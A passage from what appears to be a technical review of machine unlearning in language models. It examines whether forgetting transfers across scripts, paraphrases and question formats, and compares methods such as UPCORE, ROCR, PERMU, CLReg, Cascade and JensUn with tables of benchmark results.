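In all three cases, forgetting passes the test in Roman letters and fails it in the native script. Lizzo and Heck argue that passing a test in one form is therefore not enough evidence of privacy. The result is less clear than the pass and fail labels suggest, because unlearning also brought the native-script answers much closer to the retain-only model's. Before unlearning, every one of these p-values was below 10⁻¹¹.

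Failing this test also doesn't prove that the model still knows the facts. In the same study, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's English utility to zero, and the resulting model failed with a p-value of about 10⁻²². UNLEARN lowered utility in native-script Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage to the model may have contributed to the failure there. Skow and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that a change of script can expose knowledge, because it measures the probability of the correct answer directly.

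### Leaving out facts instead of forms

Other work suggests that a smaller forget set can do just as well, but the sets in that work leave out facts rather than forms. This lowers fact coverage, the share of the facts to be forgotten that the forget set contains. A forget set with 400 facts in six languages has 2,400 items. Dropping a tenth of the facts leaves 2,160 items in all six languages, whereas dropping three languages leaves 1,200 items that still cover all 400 facts.

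Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, leave some facts out of the forget set to limit damage to the model. They found that unlearning harms a model more when the hidden states of the forget questions are widely spread. UPCORE records the hidden state at the last token of each question and repeatedly splits the questions into groups at random. A question that ends up alone after few splits is an outlier. UPCORE drops the 10 per cent of questions that stand out most from the forget set and unlearns the rest.

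The table shows results averaged over six topics for Llama-3.1-8B after ten passes of gradient ascent on short factual prompts. The scores for forgetting and neighbouring facts use ROUGE. Neighbouring facts are related facts that the model should keep.

| Forget set | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| All facts | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
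| Random 10% removed | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

The model also forgot most of the facts that UPCORE had removed from the forget set. ROUGE on them fell from 1.00 to 0.05 with gradient ascent, 0.13 with refusal tuning and 0.23 with NPO. Removing facts at random gave similar results. Gradient ascent seems to have erased them by damaging the whole topic, since even with UPCORE it erased most of the neighbouring facts.

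UPCORE's advantage extends to rephrased prompts. Patil and colleagues plot utility against forgetting as training proceeds and measure the area under the curve. On rephrased prompts, this area was 0.279 for UPCORE, 0.257 for the full forget set and 0.262 for random removal. The area reflects both forgetting and utility, so the improvement may come entirely from less damage to utility and does not show that rephrased questions leak less.

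Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, kept only a random 5 per cent of WMDP's biology texts. With enough extra passes of RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the test questions fell from 64.7 to 28.0 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent after unlearning with the full forget set. None of three more elaborate methods for choosing the texts improved on random selection by more than its normal variation.

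These results are consistent with the evidence for covering more forms. The omitted items resemble the remaining ones in both topic and form, so forgetting spreads to them easily, whereas leaving out a language or task format removes every example of it. But in a forget set with many direct questions and a few multiple-choice items, UPCORE might treat the multiple-choice items as outliers and remove them, which would reduce form coverage.

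### What selection among paraphrases and task formats would need

No published study appears to have applied this kind of selection to paraphrase types or task formats. COVER chooses only among languages. Skow and colleagues rank paraphrase types by how much they leak, but that ranking can't determine which types to include, because putting a type that leaks a lot in the forget set does not necessarily spread forgetting well to other forms.

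The harmless questions would be easy to obtain, since Skow and colleagues already have paraphrases of TOFU's retained questions and a language model could rewrite them in other formats. But the margins may not predict anything. English paraphrases may be so similar that nearly all pairs have large margins. For task formats, the hidden state at the end of the prompt also reflects the output the model is about to produce, which is a letter in multiple choice and a word or number in a direct question. Two prompts about the same fact could therefore look unrelated even if forgetting spreads between them.

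Only unlearning experiments could settle which forms to include. With six forms, there are 41 possible forget sets of one, two or three forms, the same number that Skow and colleagues tested for each group of languages. Testing each set would take several training runs and a comparison with the retain-only model on all six forms.

The model would also need to know the facts in every form before unlearning, as Skow and colleagues' models knew them in every language. Standard TOFU training doesn't ensure this for formats. In Joshi and colleagues' study, it barely improved multiple-choice accuracy, which leaves too little knowledge in that format to compare forget sets.

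The scoring rule should also change if the aim is to keep a secret. COVER's simpler version maximises average coverage, so it may leave one form badly covered in return for small gains on several others. Maximising the lowest coverage of any omitted form would instead favour the set whose largest predicted gap is smallest. Until someone tests such a rule, a developer with room for one more form could run a first round of unlearning, measure how much of the knowledge is still accessible through each form, and add the form that leaks most.

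## Can a fact be unlearned in all forms without listing the forms?

Even a well-chosen forget set leaves some forms out, so several methods try to change something that every form of a question relies on. Some target the model's representation of the subject, since almost any request for Stephen King's birth year has to refer to him. Others reshape the hidden states of the question or the answer, or use a loss that allows long training, so that forgetting has time to spread to other forms. These methods can reduce leakage in forms not used in training, but none has yet removed the same facts from questions, cloze sentences and multiple choice.

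### Redirecting a person's name

Ye and colleagues propose Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), which makes the model process one person's name as if it were another's. It needs no forget text and no gradient training. Instead, it edits a weight matrix W in the feed-forward layers, where the model adds a subject's attributes. W is the second of the two matrices in such a layer and produces the layer's output. To redirect "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", the procedure has four steps:

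1. Run the model on five sentences containing "Stephen King". At the last token of the name, record the vector that enters W, and average the five vectors to get k.
2. Record the average hidden state after the layer for each of the two names. Subtract King's from Trump's to get R, the change that the layer's output needs.
3. Use 100,000 Wikipedia entries to estimate which input directions ordinary text uses, and build a projection P that keeps only the other directions.
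4. Add the matrix Δ to W, where

Δ = R kᵀP / (1 + kᵀPk)

For any input x, this edit changes the output by R multiplied by kᵀPx / (1 + kᵀPk). If x lies entirely in directions that ordinary text uses, Px is zero and the output does not change. If kᵀPk is 9, the edit moves the output for k nine tenths of the way to its target. For an input that partly overlaps with k, with kᵀPx = 3, it moves the output by only three tenths of that distance. The edit therefore works on a query only to the extent that the name produces an activation similar to k in that context.

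In the main experiments, Ye and colleagues edited layers 4, 5 and 6. Redirecting one person took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the first 100 people in their ORT benchmark.

| Model and query form | Before → after, facts to forget | Relative fall, facts to forget | Relative fall, facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
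| Llama-3-8B, direct question | 46.1 → 13.1 | 71.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, cloze | 77.5 → 31.3 | 59.6% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | 71.5 → 54.0 | 24.5% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, spelled out | 42.5 → 30.3 | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, direct question | 64.0 → 26.3 | 59.0% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B, cloze | 73.5 → 40.5 | 44.9% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 68.2 → 55.5 | 18.7% | 1.9% |
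| Mistral-7B, spelled out | 27.4 → 21.3 | 22.2% | 3.3% rise |

On Llama-3-8B, ROCR lowered the probability in every form more than any of the four older methods Ye and colleagues tested. On Mistral, some of those methods lowered cloze or spelled-out scores more than ROCR did, but they also damaged retained answers much more.

ROCR's advantage is that it causes more forgetting overall, though not more evenly across question formats. On Llama-3-8B, the fall on multiple choice was 0.34 times the fall on direct questions for ROCR and 0.47 times for gradient ascent. Guessing hides part of ROCR's effect on multiple choice. If the items have four options, counting only the probability above 25 per cent raises the multiple-choice fall from 24.5 to 38 per cent, which is still about half the fall on direct questions.

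The answer options may explain some of the remaining gap. If a question lists *Carrie* as an option, the title might lead the model to King even when his name no longer does. A model that had never learned about King might also beat random guessing by choosing the most plausible option. No retain-only model exists for these real people, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

When asked for King's first published novel, the edited Llama model named *The Art of the Deal*. It also placed his childhood home in Queens, New York, and in reply to another prompt called him a businessman and the 45th President. This redirection hides King's real biography, but it produces false statements about a living person that a user might believe.

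Ye and colleagues also tried a version of ROCR that redirects the name to a vector optimised to produce a refusal. It did better than standard ROCR on some tasks, but its effect varied more between forms and was strongest on direct questions. Redirecting to random noise worked slightly less well than either. When the name was redirected to another real person, more famous people generally worked better.

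ROCR also replaces everything the model associates with a person. A developer who wanted to remove only King's birth year would also remove the model's knowledge of his novels. The small losses on retained facts don't include this damage, because the benchmark is designed to test forgetting everything about the person.

### When a question uses another name

PERMU, the method of Wang and colleagues, also acts on the subject's name. As described earlier, it adds noise to the name's input vectors, then trains the model towards the resulting prediction minus C times the normal one. The noise is meant to stop the model from recognising the subject, so that it predicts from grammar and context alone.

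Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 normally and 0.20 with noise. With C = 0.1, its target is 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.11. An unrelated word with a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.15 with noise gets a target of 0.149, which ranks it above the correct answer. With C = 0.3, the correct answer's target would be −0.07. Unless the software clips negative values, the loss would keep lowering that answer's probability without limit, as gradient ascent does. This may be why utility fell sharply at that setting.

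PERMU's effectiveness on reworded questions depended on the number of authors to forget. The table gives the probability (in per cent) of the correct answer on TOFU's rephrased questions for Llama-2-7B. Residual access again uses the instruction-only model as a stand-in for the model before unlearning.

| Authors to forget | Retain-only | Instruction only | PERMU | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
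| 2 | 15.5 | 69.0 | 14.8 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 64.2 | 30.1 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 64.5 | 38.0 | 0.49 |

The unlearned model matches the retain-only model with two authors, but about half of the original gap remains with 20. PERMU still left less of the facts intact than the other methods on the rephrased questions, but it did not remove them. On rephrased Harry Potter questions, the probability was 56.6 per cent after PERMU, compared with 63.1 per cent after NPO and 19.6 per cent for the retain-only model.

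PERMU's composite utility score hides some of the damage to retained knowledge. With ten authors to forget, PERMU had the highest score of all the methods, 64.9. But the probability of correct answers about retained TOFU authors was 88.2 per cent, while every other method kept it above 94. The composite stayed high because PERMU raised the scores on real authors and world facts above the retain-only model's. PERMU also replaces forgotten facts with made-up ones. For the author whose genre is French literature, the model answered "erotica" to the original question and "mythology" to the rephrased one.

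PERMU's results on aliases and reversed questions suggest limits to what a method based on the subject's name can unlearn. As noted earlier, PERMU barely improved on gradient ascent when a question used an alias. Wang and colleagues also tested reversed questions, such as asking "Who is the father of Prince William?" after unlearning the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" With PERMU, correct answers to such questions remained at 56.5 per cent, compared with 54.8 for ULD and 17.0 for the retain-only model.

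ROCR may have the same weakness, though ORT has no separate test of aliases or reverse questions. The question "Which novelist wrote *Carrie*?" doesn't contain King's name, so the edit has nothing to redirect until the model starts to answer. Ye and colleagues do print one prompt that uses only the surname, which mentions "King's stories" and asks where he was born. The edited model did not reveal the birthplace.

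### Reshaping the hidden states

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to bring different wordings of a forget question together inside the model. A language model first writes five paraphrases of each question. During training, their method, CLReg, averages the hidden states across each text's tokens to get one vector per text. It then increases the similarity between a forget question and its paraphrase, and decreases the similarity between that question and retained examples. For one forget question f, its paraphrase f⁺ and a retained example r, the loss is

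−2τ · log σ((s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r)) / τ)

where s is the cosine similarity, σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and τ controls how sharply the loss responds. With an invented τ of 0.2, similarities of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.7 to the retained example give a loss of 0.125. If the similarity to the retained example falls to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.019.

This loss doesn't directly make any answer less likely, so the developer adds it to an ordinary unlearning method. If all wordings of a question have similar hidden states, a change that blocks the answer to one should also affect the others, and it should affect retained questions less if their hidden states are different. CLReg still needs a list of paraphrases, and none of these paraphrases changes the task format.

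On TOFU, adding CLReg to SimNPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of the forget answers from 0.108 to 0.018 and raised its utility from 0.673 to 0.698. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probability fell only from 0.117 to 0.109. Adding CLReg to gradient difference weakened forgetting on the 8B model, raising the probability from 0.005 to 0.327, while utility rose from 0.539 to 0.674. Only one of the ten combinations on TOFU, gradient difference with CLReg on the 3B model, passed the dataset's statistical comparison with a retain-only model.

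Tang and Khanna also tested whether separating the hidden states helps by itself. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for five passes with CLReg and a retain loss, then for ten passes with ordinary SimNPO. The combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.771, compared with 0.734 after 15 passes of SimNPO alone. They also measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model completes exactly after seeing the question and the beginning of the answer. It had fallen from 0.890 to 0.434 before the SimNPO stage began. So rearranging the hidden states disrupted recall to some extent even without a loss that penalised the answers.

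When combined with SimNPO or gradient difference, but not with NPO, CLReg made unlearned facts harder to recover by retraining on a tenth of the forget set. Tang and Khanna conclude that it slows relearning rather than preventing it. Training with CLReg took 34 to 49 per cent longer. The main TOFU results do not separate original from reworded questions, so they don't show whether bringing paraphrases together reduces leakage through new wordings.

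Cascade, the method of Yu and colleagues, intervenes at three points between the question and the answer, and adds an ordinary retain loss:

- The path loss finds the 20 parts of the network whose activations are most elevated on the forget set compared with the retain set, and penalises the excess.
- The representation loss maps the hidden states of the answer tokens in those parts into a ball and pulls them towards its centre. Distances in this space grow rapidly towards the edge. A point halfway to the edge is 1.1 units from the centre, and a point nine tenths of the way is 2.9 units away. Yu and colleagues expect answers near the centre to be harder to tell apart.
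- The decoding loss lowers the probability of the forget answers, as gradient ascent does, with an added term that compares them with the retained answers.

In the test of five query types described earlier, Cascade gave the exact answer in 0.10 per cent of replies on average, and its ROUGE score was far below that of every other method. But NPO never gave the exact answer, and both methods scored below the retain-only model on ROUGE. The test therefore doesn't show that Cascade's internal losses prevent leakage better than NPO does.

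Cascade's internal losses help mainly in combination with its decoding loss, which directly penalizes the answer. On the original questions, Llama-3.2-3B had a ROUGE of 0.02 and an extraction strength of 0.18 after full Cascade. Without the decoding loss, these rose to 0.83 and 0.78. With only the decoding loss, they were 0.26 and 0.64, so the internal losses make a large difference when the prompt supplies the start of the answer.

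That protection was much weaker on some other models. The table shows extraction strength on TOFU's 10 per cent split. The last two columns give the results of the residual-access formula for extraction strength and for the probability of the answer.

| Model | Extraction strength, before | Retain-only | Cascade | Residual access, extraction | Residual access, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
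| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

On Qwen3-4B, Cascade made the full answers less likely than they are for the retain-only model, but half of the original access remained when the prompt included the start of the answer. The forgetting therefore depended on the form of the request. On Gemma, replies to ordinary questions had a ROUGE score of only 0.01, but extraction strength was still 0.74. RMU left extraction strength at 0.07 on Qwen3-4B and 0.06 on Gemma, lower than in the retain-only models.

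Cascade worked better on a multiple-choice test after training only on running text. It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 40.4 to 23.6 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, which uses the same format, went from 62.2 to 63.8 per cent, so the model could still answer multiple-choice questions in general. NPO also brought the cybersecurity score close to chance, at 27.6 per cent, but it cut MMLU accuracy to 31.6 per cent.

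This is good evidence that forgetting can spread from text to option letters. However, the original model scored only 15 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. The results also do not include open questions about the same facts. RMU also lowered multiple-choice scores on WMDP after training on text, so this kind of transfer does not require Cascade's three losses.

### A bounded loss on the reply

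The loss of Singh and colleagues, JensUn, doesn't search for a shared internal representation. For each forget question, it trains the model to reply "No idea", repeated or cut to the length of the original answer. It measures the distance between the model's prediction P and the target Q by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The JSD cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no limit. A second JSD term keeps the model's predictions on retained questions close to those of the original model.

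The size of the early steps also matters. If q is the current probability of the target token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a total size of 2(1 − q) for the ordinary refusal-tuning loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for the JSD. When q is 0.001, the total is about 2.0 for the refusal-tuning loss and 0.007 for the JSD. When q is 0.5, the totals are 1.0 and 0.27.

Training with the JSD therefore starts with small updates towards refusal. This matters because the model still matches the original at that point, so the retain loss would not counteract a large update. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the KL version damaged the quality of general replies early in training, and it never recovered. The JSD version kept quality almost constant, which makes long training practical.

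Because of this long training, JensUn leaked none of the 100 historical facts through unseen paraphrases or cloze sentences in the test described earlier. After 400 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on unrelated topics or on the retain set recovered little of the forgotten knowledge. Singh and colleagues also report little or no recovery of held-out facts after training on part of the forget set, or after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits.

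This forgetting also removed some knowledge the model was meant to keep. The main leakage score depends on whether a reply contains the answer, so a model that has learned to say "No idea" could pass while still giving the correct answer a high probability, as a refusal-trained model did in Yu and colleagues' comparison. JensUn's resistance to retraining makes this less likely, but measuring the probabilities of the correct answers would test it directly.

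### Formats absent from training

The methods faced very different tests, so their headline results do not rank them by how well forgetting spreads across forms.

| Method | What it uses to unlearn | Untrained forms tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCR | Five sentences with the person's name | Direct question, cloze, multiple choice, spelled out | Falls of 25 to 71% on Llama-3-8B |
| PERMU | Direct questions | Rewordings, aliases, reverse questions | Matches the retain-only model on rewordings for 2 authors, not for 10 or 20 |
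| CLReg | Forget examples and question paraphrases | Multiple choice on WMDP | Better combined score, no comparison across forms |
| Cascade | Questions for TOFU, text for WMDP | Reworded, clue and extraction prompts; multiple choice on WMDP | Few exact answers; near chance on multiple choice; high extraction strength on two models |
| JensUn | Direct questions | Paraphrases and cloze | None of 100 facts leaked |

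None of these methods has been shown to make a model forget a fact regardless of the form of the query. ROCR was tested on the same facts in the most varied forms, and its effect was about three times as large on direct questions as on multiple choice. JensUn came closest to complete forgetting, but that result is for questions and cloze sentences, which both ask for the answer in the same words, so it doesn't show whether the model could still pick the answer from a list. Cascade was tested on both questions and multiple choice, but the two kinds of test used different facts.

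Running JensUn and Cascade on ORT would show whether their results extend to all four of its formats. A stricter test would use invented facts that the model has learned in every format, so that a retain-only model could provide a baseline for not knowing them in each. It should also include reverse questions, because a method that acts on the subject's name may leave the fact accessible through questions that omit the name.
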